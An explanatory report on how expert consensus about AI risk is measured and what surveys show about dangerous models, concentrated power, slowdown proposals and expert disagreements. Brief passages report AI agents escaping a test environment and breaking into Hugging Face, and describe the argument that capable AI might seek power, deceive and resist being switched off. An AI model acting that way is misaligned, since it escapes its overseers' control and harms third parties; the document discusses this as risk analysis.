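"Don't know" answers cause a similar problem. If 14 of 20 experts agree with a statement, two disagree and four don't know, agreement is 70% when everyone is counted but 87.5% when the four who don't know are left out. With a threshold of 85%, only the second calculation gives consensus. *Lung Ultrasound-Guided Non-Fiberobronchoscopic Bronchoalveolar Lavage for Neonatal Atelectatic Pulmonary Disease Treatment*, a guideline on treating newborns' lungs, kept uncertain experts in the total, so their answers counted against consensus. That makes sense for a medical recommendation, which should rest on positive support. If the aim is to find out whether informed people disagree, it makes more sense to leave those answers out and report their number separately.

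Without a "don't know" option, unsure experts may choose the middle of the scale and appear to hold a moderate view. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, warn that this could produce a consensus of "collective ignorance". Only 20% of the 287 Delphi studies they reviewed reported offering a way to avoid a clear judgement, such as "don't know" or a middle category.

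### Is the rule fixed in advance?

Because so many rules are defensible, a researcher who chooses one after seeing the answers can decide how much consensus to report. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* cites Grant and colleagues, who argue that the choice of measure can change a study's conclusions dramatically and that readers need a registered analysis plan to rule this out.

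Schifano and Niederberger reviewed Delphi studies in health and found that 36% reported fixing their rule for consensus in advance, 3% reported setting it afterwards, and 61% did not make the timing clear. Most of the studies (81%) used percentage agreement, with a median threshold of 75% and a range of 40% to 100%. Reporting is probably worse overall, because the reviewers had already excluded 194 papers that did not clearly describe a Delphi study or did not clearly define consensus. There is no comparable count for AI.

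### Probabilities and divided panels

Rules that count answers within one point of each other as agreement work fairly well for ratings, where one step means roughly the same thing anywhere on the scale, but less well for probabilities. Estimates of 50% and 51% are practically identical, but estimates of 0.1% and 1.1%, also one percentage point apart, differ by a factor of eleven. If the estimates are for a possible disaster, a government could act on the higher one but not the lower.

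Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for the severity of harm. They asked each expert to spread 100 points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and reported the average distribution. Asking for a single level would have hidden each expert's uncertainty.

An average can still mislead when a few estimates are much higher than the rest. If ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 20 and 60%, the mean is 10% and the median is 2.5%. Eight of the ten estimates are below the mean, which would fall to 4.4% without the highest one. So "experts put the risk at 10%" would be a poor description of what most of them think.

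The mean is still the right number for some purposes. A decision-maker who thinks each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right should use the mean of their estimates, 10%. The median describes the typical expert, but it would stay at 2.5% even if the highest estimate rose from 60% to 99%. A report should give both figures, and ideally all the estimates.

No single measure of spread can show whether a panel has split into camps. Consider these two sets of ratings:

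- 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8
- 0, 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 7, 9, 10

Suppose two panels of experts each give answers with a mean of 5, a median of 5 and a variance of 9. In one panel, half the experts answer 2 and half answer 8, while in the other, some experts cluster in the middle and the rest are scattered around them. A bar chart of the answers makes the difference obvious.

In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) found a split of this kind when 23 experts rated principles for AI in teaching on a nine-point scale. He had defined consensus in advance as an interquartile range of 1 or less and at least 70% of ratings at 8 or 9. The principle that AI should enable "flow" (deep absorption in a task) had a median of 7, which suggests mild approval, but its interquartile range was 4. On emotional questions, about 45% of the experts thought AI could improve the atmosphere for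 learning, while about 55% had fundamental concerns, for example about manipulation.

Even the full distribution of ratings doesn't show why experts gave them. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, call the usual 70–80% thresholds arbitrary and compare experts' written reasons as well. They class an item as "conditional consensus" if the ratings differ only because experts had different circumstances in mind. For example, one expert might support releasing a model's code while thinking of small models, and another might oppose it while thinking of large ones. Each might accept the other's view once they had specified the size. However, one organiser has to judge whether the reasons are compatible, and that judgement is harder to check than a percentage.

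### Stability and correctness

Consensus depends on how close people's answers are to each other, and stability on whether those answers change between rounds, so a panel can be stable and deeply divided. In Autenrieth's study, 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same between the second and third rounds, and only two more principles reached consensus. Further rounds would probably not have produced agreement on the rest.

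Agreement can also be unstable if people moved towards the majority in the last round and might move again. Few organisers check for this. Schifano and Niederberger found that only 9% of studies used stability to decide when to stop. Some organisers remove an item once it reaches consensus, so they can't test whether that consensus is stable.

Measured agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind if dissenters drop out between rounds. When 21 of 30 experts agree, the share is 70%, but it rises to 84% if five of the nine dissenters leave. In the MIT and Queensland study, 79% of the experts completed all three rounds. Researchers can check for this effect by recalculating the earlier results using only the experts who stayed.

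A panel can reach consensus, or give stable answers, and still be wrong. If the ratings for items A and B had been forecasts of a quantity that turned out to be 5, both means would have been off by 3, despite the large difference in variance. Everyone would have been wrong by at least 2 points on item A, while the three people who disagreed with the majority would have made the best forecasts on item B.

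### Sorting the items

Many reports sort items into "consensus" and "no consensus", so questions that nobody can answer end up in the same group as questions that people answer confidently in opposite ways. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* used three groups instead. It accepted statements with at least 85% agreement, asked again about those with 70–85%, and treated the rest as divergence.

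A similar procedure can use ratings from 0 to 10 to classify items as shared, uncertain or divisive. The cut-offs below are a matter of judgement, and organisers could defend others if they chose them in advance.

1. Before the first round, publish the rule, the treatment of "don't know" answers and the smallest number of ratings an item needs.
2. After each round, plot all the ratings and divide them into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). Report the "don't know" answers separately.
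3. Call an item **shared** if one band holds at least 80% of the ratings. If that band is low or high, the opposite band must hold no more than 10%.
4. Call an item **divisive** if the low and high bands each hold at least 20%, and still do after the experts have read each other's reasons and answered again.
5. Call everything else **uncertain**, along with any item that many experts could not rate or whose ratings are still moving.

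Item A is shared because all its ratings are high. Item B has 70% high and 20% low ratings, so it is divisive if the split remains after another round.

When experts estimate probabilities, organisers can compare the ranges they give. Narrow ranges close together suggest a shared view, and wide ranges that overlap suggest uncertainty. If the ranges are narrow and far apart, the experts disagree.

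## What do experts agree on about dangerous models and concentrated power?

The OECD's expert group converged in 2023 on controlling dangerous models and limiting concentrations of power. People who share those aims can still disagree about how big the problem is, who should deal with it, which measures to use and what they would give up for them. Researchers have since asked other panels a lot about the problem and who is responsible, less about measures, and almost nothing about trade-offs.

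### How big is the problem?

The most detailed evidence comes from the MIT and Queensland Delphi study, which recruited 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI lab or a policy think tank, or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. Some were invited and others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

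The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The 24 risks, which range from toxic content to new weapons, came from an MIT database that draws on 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For every risk, the experts spread their 100 points across the levels of harm twice, once for each of two scenarios covering the next five years. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. The five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual were:

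| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval for that mean | Mean chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

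"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, break into computers or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. Risks that require a person to use the AI as a weapon belong under weapons and cyberattacks instead. "Power centralisation" means that power and resources gather with those who own or have access to powerful AI, and the benefits are unfairly shared as a result. A different panel therefore ranked both of the OECD group's themes near the top two years later. The order within the top five means little, because the mean severities differ by only 0.05.

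Saeri and colleagues lead with the finding that experts, on average, gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The experts did not reach consensus on this. The researchers describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks. An average can be above that level even if most experts' estimates are below it. For example, the average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, which would result if a quarter of the experts said 60% and the rest said about 9%.

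The experts did in fact "diverge sharply" on how likely the catastrophic outcomes are. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement where there is no historical record to go by, and their examples include dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. So the two themes that OECD members agreed were important are among those where this panel disagreed more about the odds. (The intervals in the table don't measure that disagreement. They show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and a larger panel would have narrower intervals even if its members were just as divided.)

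Adding the 18 risks together also doesn't show that some catastrophe is almost certain, because the researchers did not ask for the chance that at least one will happen, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

"Catastrophe" here can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. Saeri and colleagues combined these to compare 24 very different risks on one scale. If they had counted only deaths, mass surveillance would have looked harmless. They chose ten areas of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, and adapted the best existing severity scales they could find. They acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equally bad, and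 that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

After a pilot with six experts, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year and work on global catastrophes tends to use the higher figure. The change left no separate level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

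The estimated 18% chance of catastrophe from power centralisation covers outcomes other than a million deaths. One expert may have been thinking of a dictatorship that nobody can remove and another of a huge financial loss. Such estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues note that in earlier forecasting tournaments, where a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

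The panel was also divided about priorities. All the experts, whatever their specialism, chose the three risks that worried them most. Some 23.5% included power centralisation and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. Both figures are well above the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random, but more than three-quarters of the panel left each risk out.

AI researchers in general seem less focused on extreme dangers than specialists in AI risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, with an open question about what worried them most. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the threat to humanity's survival was not the main answer. This is compatible with the OECD group's concern about dangerous models, since a model can do serious damage without threatening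 everyone's survival. People who agree that some models are dangerous may therefore have very different dangers in mind.

### Will power become concentrated?

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts how AI would affect the distribution of power by 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from April to June 2026, although only 237 people answered every section. CFR recruited respondents from its members and a network of partner institutes. Of those who gave their location, 84% lived in North America, and only 17% of those who gave a profession worked in AI or computer science research.

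Respondents moved a slider between a concentrated world, where only two or three actors can build the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems, and a diffused world, where dozens can. 46% of respondents leaned toward the concentrated world and 54% toward the diffused one. Only 10% put the slider near the middle, so most had definite but opposing views.

CFR suggests that the two camps disagree about the future cost of frontier AI. If better models keep requiring more data and computing power, few organisations will be able to afford them, but many will if someone finds a cheaper way to build them. Forecasts also varied by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration but only 32% of those aged 65 or over. Excluding the oldest group would reverse the overall result, with about 57% of the remaining respondents expecting concentration.

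The experts agreed more about political power. Three-quarters expected non-state organisations to gain leverage relative to states, and nearly 70% thought that, of these, AI labs and large technology firms would gain the most. On the economy, 68% expected the productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or to a few private actors.

"Concentration of power" can therefore refer to who can build the best models, who influences governments or who gets the money, and experts agree about some of these more than others. A law to stop two or three companies from monopolising frontier AI would target an outcome that more than half of CFR's respondents did not expect, while a law on lobbying by AI companies would address something closer to what most of them expected. These answers are forecasts, so someone who predicts that companies will gain leverage may not think that governments should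 prevent it.

### Who is at risk, and who should act?

The MIT and Queensland experts rated how vulnerable seven groups are to AI risks. They considered the most vulnerable to be people who use AI and people affected by others' use of it, such as job applicants whom a company screens with software. Both groups had median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Most of these ratings met the 90% condition for consensus, including the rating of users as extremely vulnerable to power centralisation.

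The experts rated companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data as the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. AI developers were in between, at 3 or 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation but not most of the direct harm. Of the 14 economic sectors listed, the experts saw information, finance and national security as the most exposed.

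Experts gave developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and gave the affected public ratings of 2 or 3. One expert argued that ordinary people lack the power to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible would misplace the blame.

The same gap exists in aviation, where passengers suffer most in a crash but manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Compulsory standards, inspections and liability give manufacturers a reason to protect passengers. Saeri and colleagues argue that AI has few such mechanisms. A developer who delays a model to make it safer bears all the losses from the delay, while other people get most of the benefit.

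This is the strongest agreement in the study, but the ratings leave some room for interpretation because "responsibility" combined who ought to act, who has the skills and resources to act, and who contributes to the harm. An expert might rate a government highly because it has a duty to protect the public, and a company highly because it built the dangerous product. Saeri and colleagues think that experts who disagreed about responsibility did so mostly because their values differed. More data would not settle, for example, whether a cloud provider should be responsible for what its customers' AI systems do.

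Giving developers the main responsibility for addressing concentrated power is a problem because they are often the ones gaining the power. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" for this reason. Governments are the alternative, but only 5% of the foreign-policy experts expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035. The group also named regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials meant to supervise them, as one of the most likely sources of instability.

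### Which measures, and at what cost?

The MIT and Queensland panel did not rate any particular policy. The researchers described "pragmatic mitigations" in only one sentence because they feared that details such as a share of GDP would anchor people's answers. One expert may have imagined compulsory safety tests and another a treaty limiting computing power, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is the average effect of whatever measures each expert had in mind.

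The experts may have seen power centralisation as harder to fix than competitive dynamics. Between the scenarios, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by only about 40% for power centralisation, from 18% to 11%, but by almost 60% for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether they imagined the same measures for both problems, but it fits their written comments that market forces keep power concentrated.

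The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that experts "point to three implications": stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. The researchers drew these sensible conclusions from the panel's ratings. The panel might have supported them, but it wasn't asked. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't clarify how best to hold each group accountable.

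Jonas Schuett and colleagues did ask about specific measures in an earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They wrote to 92 experts at AI labs, universities and civil-society organisations, and 51 replied, a response rate of 55%. The respondents rated 50 statements about what labs trying to build AGI should do. On average, they agreed with all 50. For each of these five practices, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly:

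- assessing the risks of a model before releasing it
- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- having outside organisations audit models
- restricting how customers may use them
- "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave

With 51 respondents, 98% means that all but one agreed. They agreed on who should act and roughly how, which goes well beyond agreeing that dangerous models are a problem. A lab can plainly fail to follow the statement that labs should allow outside audits, unlike the OECD's "controlled training and deployment".

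But respondents could agree with all 50 statements because they did not have to choose between them. The statement about audits doesn't specify who picks the auditor, how much the auditor may see, or whether a bad result stops the release. It also doesn't mention any downsides, and an expert who wants audits may feel differently about one that delays a valuable medical model by a year. The survey was also about what labs should do, and someone who thinks a lab should run a test may still oppose a law that requires it.

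There is less evidence that experts agree on how to limit concentrated power. The OECD's policy priorities included limits on concentration, but experts who support that priority could have in mind breaking up large companies, public investment in computing power, open-source models or taxes on AI profits. Some of these could make dangerous models harder to control.

### When controlling models concentrates power

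A government could require companies to have a licence before they train or sell powerful models. Suppose the testing, security and legal work for the licence cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $10 billion and 40% for one that makes $50 million. The small company might give up, sell itself to the large one or never start. The rule would have made AI easier to supervise and left the large company with fewer competitors.

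Restricted release has a similar effect. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off dangerous customers, but it can also raise prices, shut out rivals and decide which researchers may study the model. It loses most of that power if it publishes the model for anyone to download, but then it can't take the model back if somebody uses it to build a weapon.

Conversely, policies that help more companies and countries reach the frontier would spread power, but they would also increase the number of developers who might make a serious mistake. More competitors could speed up the race, and the MIT and Queensland panel rated competitive dynamics as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities.

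CFR's survey gives some idea of how experts see this. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire, combined the number of capable actors with the state of international rules to produce four possible futures:

| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Few can build frontier AI** | Contested hegemony | Regulated bipolarity |
| **Many can build frontier AI** | Fragmented multipolarity | Inclusive governance |

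Someone who wants strong common controls and widely spread power would choose inclusive governance. But more than 80% of respondents rated the coherence of governance in 2035 below the middle of the scale, so fewer than one in five could have expected that future.

Respondents also judged how certain events would change their forecasts. More than 70% said that a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent, and 43% said that it would concentrate AI capabilities. Brandt and Segal found the 43% figure surprising and suggest that respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control, which limits how many countries may have the weapons. More than 70% also expected a serious accident to lead to more coherent governance, and more than 60% expected it to concentrate capabilities.

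This does not show that control and dispersed power are incompatible. Most respondents did not expect a treaty to concentrate capabilities, and CFR asked about treaties in general, not about licences or release rules. Supporters of stricter control also have several replies.

One option is to apply the expensive rules only to the most powerful models, so that a start-up making software for dentists would be exempt. This protects most small companies, but it does little for those that want to compete at the frontier, where power is most likely to concentrate.

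Another argument is that AI would become concentrated even without licences. Saeri and colleagues' experts pointed to the savings from large-scale computing, the advantages companies get from their own models, and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. If only three companies can afford to train a frontier model anyway, requiring a licence may not reduce that number, and it gives the public some say over what those companies do. The public has that say only if the regulator stays independent, which is why regulatory capture is such an important concern.

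Governments could also use different laws for the two problems. Saeri and colleagues think that safety measures built into models can't fix problems of market structure, which need competition policy and protections for workers. A government might require every frontier developer to pass the same tests while forbidding the largest from buying rivals. It could also pay for independent testing, so that the cost of a licence falls less heavily on smaller companies.

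The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to pursue both aims at once. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers propose delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) until 2040. They would slow research, make the labs more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. If the slowdown held, weaker competitors would have time to catch up. The plan depends on whether anyone could hold more developers to the slower pace, since each new one might break the agreement.

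### Does the 2023 view against a ban still hold?

In September 2023, OECD officials had the impression that the expert group thought a full ban on advanced AI would do more harm than good. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) says that in March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, had already published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

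The large survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues provides a baseline from the summer of 2024. About four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). In the same survey, 54% expected more benefits than risks and only 9% expected the reverse. Opposing maximum speed is a mild position, since it is compatible with a small delay for safety tests as well as with a ban.

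In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Stuart Russell, a co-chair of the OECD group, signed the statement. He commented that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, because it simply required adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers consider dangerous.

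Russell's comment shows that these positions are hard to compare. A full ban on advanced AI would presumably cover systems that companies already sell, whereas the 2025 statement covers only far more advanced systems and specifies when the prohibition should end. Someone could consistently have opposed a full ban in 2023 and signed the statement two years later.

Support for slowing down became much more visible in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the pace of development might have to be managed to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

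In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing that progress. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. They asked for the ability to slow down, so a person could sign without thinking it was already time to do so.

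*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a stronger position than opposing maximum speed, but the combined figure doesn't show how many researchers wanted each policy. If the total were 55%, for example, the share who wanted to stop could be 10% or 45%, with the rest wanting only to slow down.

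The change since 2024 is also hard to measure, because opposing "as fast as possible" and favouring "slowing or stopping" are answers to different questions, so the percentages could differ even if nobody had changed their mind. The response rate and the choice of researchers also matter, since people who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. Public statements have a related weakness, because they show how many people signed but not how many read the text and declined.

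On this evidence, a large share of AI researchers would now accept or welcome a slower pace, and some prominent experts want a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. There is no good evidence that most experts support a full ban on advanced AI, so the view that OECD officials recorded in 2023 may well still hold if it is limited to a full ban. It does not show that experts oppose slowing down.

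Much of the remaining disagreement is about other countries. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that America cannot pause because China will not. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China has called the American labs' proposal a "Cold War tactic". This is the conflict between control and dispersed power on an international scale. A slowdown that freezes everyone's position benefits whoever is ahead, so a country that is behind has reason to suspect the motives of those who propose it.

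*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is more hopeful. It models the choice between racing and joining a moratorium on superintelligence, and finds that a moratorium serves a country's own interests if the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with the gains from winning. It suggests that governments' growing alarm is bringing them closer to that point. An expert who accepts this might support a ban that bound both America and China but oppose one that bound only her own country. If a survey asked only whether she favoured a ban, her answer would not show which kind she meant.

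## Which questions divide experts, and why?

Informed people continue to disagree about five questions on AI: how soon it will match people at most work, whether humanity could lose control of it with catastrophic results, whether companies should release powerful models openly, whether AGI is a coherent concept, and whether present or later harms deserve priority. They may disagree because they define a word differently, expect different outcomes, care about different things, or know different arguments. It helps to know which reason applies, because a shared definition can end a dispute about words, but no experiment can show how much the interests of future generations should count.

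People often don't state the premises behind their disagreements. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about the risks of AI. They traced each conclusion to its premises, which could be definitions, facts, forecasts, causal claims or value judgements. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers left out about 40% of the definitions and value judgements their arguments needed, but only 9% of the facts. The models had to infer the missing premises, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. Two guests could therefore argue about forecasts without mentioning that they also disagree about what is worth protecting.

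### How soon will AI match people at most work?

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was what the first human-level AI would look like, where "human-level" means able to do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Seven expected a larger, modified version of the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different.

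Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that deep learning had produced all the breakthroughs since 2010 and that nothing suggested this would change. Progress might also speed up sharply once AI can do AI research, because it would no longer be limited by how few decisions human researchers can make in a day. Four interviewees thought a very fast transition was likely, and one thought it was unlikely.

Adam Gleave said that developers would eventually run out of training data. Daniel Filan recalled that when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was the latest breakthrough, many people expected general intelligence to resemble it. He suggested that people might be making the same mistake with language models. He also doubted that human-level language models would transform the economy by themselves. He compared a company that had them to one that could hire unlimited graduates but would soon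 run out of people to supervise them.

AI has advanced a great deal since these interviews, and further progress will settle some of these points. But people who agree about when a technology will arrive may still disagree about what follows. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI risk work with 11 sceptics. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median sceptic gave AI a 90% chance of outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 88%. But when the two groups estimated the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to have such an effect, and that humans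 would still be needed for a long list of odd tasks.

### Could people lose control of AI?

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who puts it at effectively zero.

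The argument for worrying about AI starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. A capable AI system might therefore seek power and resist being switched off even if nobody gave it those aims. Gleave argued that the system wouldn't need to be superhuman, since a thousand copies of someone like him, working constantly, could do great damage. Yampolskiy compared guaranteeing permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Humanity could not learn from a fatal mistake the way it learns from ordinary security failures.

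LeCun expects people to build AI gradually and develop countermeasures as they go, as they have with earlier technologies. If an AI system tries to manipulate someone, he expects that person's AI assistant to be at least as clever and to block the attempt, much as a spam filter does. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Alex Turner, another of McLean's interviewees, noted that language models usually grasp what a person wants from a few words. He thought this undermined the old fear that a machine would follow instructions literally, with disastrous results. He also thought that if AI did take over, it would be because a human told it to.

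Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's reasoning with Yampolskiy's. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They differ on how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. They therefore disagree mostly about forecasts and causes, and hardly at all about values.

The same team paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one and found that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. For conclusions about jobs, only 37% did. An optimist who says AI will make society richer and a pessimist who says it will ruin many clerks may both be right, so they disagree less than they seem to.

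### Should companies release powerful models openly?

Nora Belrose, whom McLean also interviewed, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5%. She therefore wanted everyone to have their own AI system, so that an elite could not keep the benefits to itself. She accepted that open models make misuse easier, but did not think the risk of terrorism was large enough to outweigh the gains. She also expected open competitors to take revenue from the leading companies, leaving them less money to make AI more powerful.

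Opponents of open release stress what a malicious user could do with a model that nobody can withdraw. One interviewee saw the misuse of open models as a threat to humanity's survival. Four others were more worried about carelessness at the companies that keep their models private, so fear of catastrophe alone does not determine an expert's position on open release.

Better evidence about how much an open model helps an attacker would narrow this dispute but might not end it. Suppose everyone agreed that releasing a certain model would raise the chance of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point and cut the chance of permanent inequality by three. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should support the release, but someone who thinks the attack would be ten times worse should oppose it.

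### Is AGI a coherent concept?

Members of the OECD's expert group disagreed about whether the concept of AGI made sense at all, according to the OECD summary of their June 2024 meeting. Some wanted to study how governments should prepare if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner.

One difficulty is that AGI has many definitions. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many of them. In 1997, Mark Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reporters later found that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition, systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could easily meet one of these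 definitions but not another. If several companies sold AI that did most office work, competition might keep any of them from earning $100 billion. A system could also earn that much by doing one valuable thing extremely well.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" can't serve as a definition of AGI. People differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine the scores. Humans also aren't general problem-solvers in any formal sense, so a machine that matched them wouldn't be one either.

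Others think the concept needs a better measure. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as balanced competence in abilities such as reasoning, planning and memory. A system that scores 100 on eight abilities and 0 on two has the same average as one that scores 80 on all ten, but the first would fail at any job that needs one of its missing abilities. The paper therefore proposes measures that penalise such gaps, though it acknowledges that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

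In 2023, a research team claimed to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. More tests could not have settled that dispute. The paper adds that "intelligence" is also a term of praise, so each side has a reason to define it in its own favour.

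### Present harms or later ones?

People who put present harms first can point to victims and evidence. At the OECD meeting, one member wanted the group to concentrate on the risks with the best empirical support. Another argued that AI systems could cause tremendous problems without reaching AGI, and that big technology companies often encourage talk of AGI because it helps them raise money. On this view, attention is limited, and speculation about superintelligence diverts it from people already hurt by biased or intrusive systems.

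Those who put later harms first reply that the worst ones may be irreversible. Laws and international agreements take years, so a government that waits for clear evidence may start too late. If a catastrophe would prevent future generations from existing, even a small chance of averting it could be worth a lot.

A numerical rating can hide this split. The European experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues rated the risks of AI over the next two decades quite similarly, with an average of 3.95 out of 5. But their written comments showed that some were thinking of social harms in the near or medium term and others of a threat to humanity's survival.

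The two priorities also overlap. One of these experts thought talk of safety was "partly reductive" but could make international cooperation possible. Some of Field's respondents expected catastrophe to come from slow damage to society, such as growing inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world. For them, present harms are an early stage of later ones.

### What divided the European panel?

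Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 specialists in digital and AI policy to take part in their Policy Delphi. The first round, in April and May 2024, received 22 responses, which showed where opinions differed most. The second round, which ended in June, asked about more concrete policies and received 19 responses, 12 of them from people who had answered the first. Three of the 29 participants across both rounds came from industry.

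The table compares some of the most and least contested second-round items, which respondents rated from 1 to 5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Item | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new scientific body for AI is an important forum | 3.42 | 1.57 | 3 |
| International agreements and treaties are an important forum | 3.58 | 1.30 | 2.5 |
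| International cooperation should focus mainly on frontier AI safety | 2.68 | 1.29 | 2 |
| The EU should rely on industry self-regulation | 1.95 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Resources for enforcement are important | 4.44 | 0.90 | 1 |
| The EU should build more public computing and data resources | 4.42 | 0.61 | 1 |

Experts disagreed most about the scientific body, but the question gave two quite different examples. One was a version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research, and the other was a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. An expert who wanted a laboratory might see no point in another panel that writes reports, so some of the spread in answers may come from experts picturing different bodies.

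Differing expectations could explain the result on treaties. In the first round, 86% of respondents thought it desirable to have strong global rules or institutions for AI by the end of the decade, but the average rating was 4.38 for desirability and only 2.91 for probability. Someone can want a treaty very much and still consider treaties unimportant because they think the great powers won't sign one that works. A reader who saw only the importance ratings might mistake this for a difference in values.

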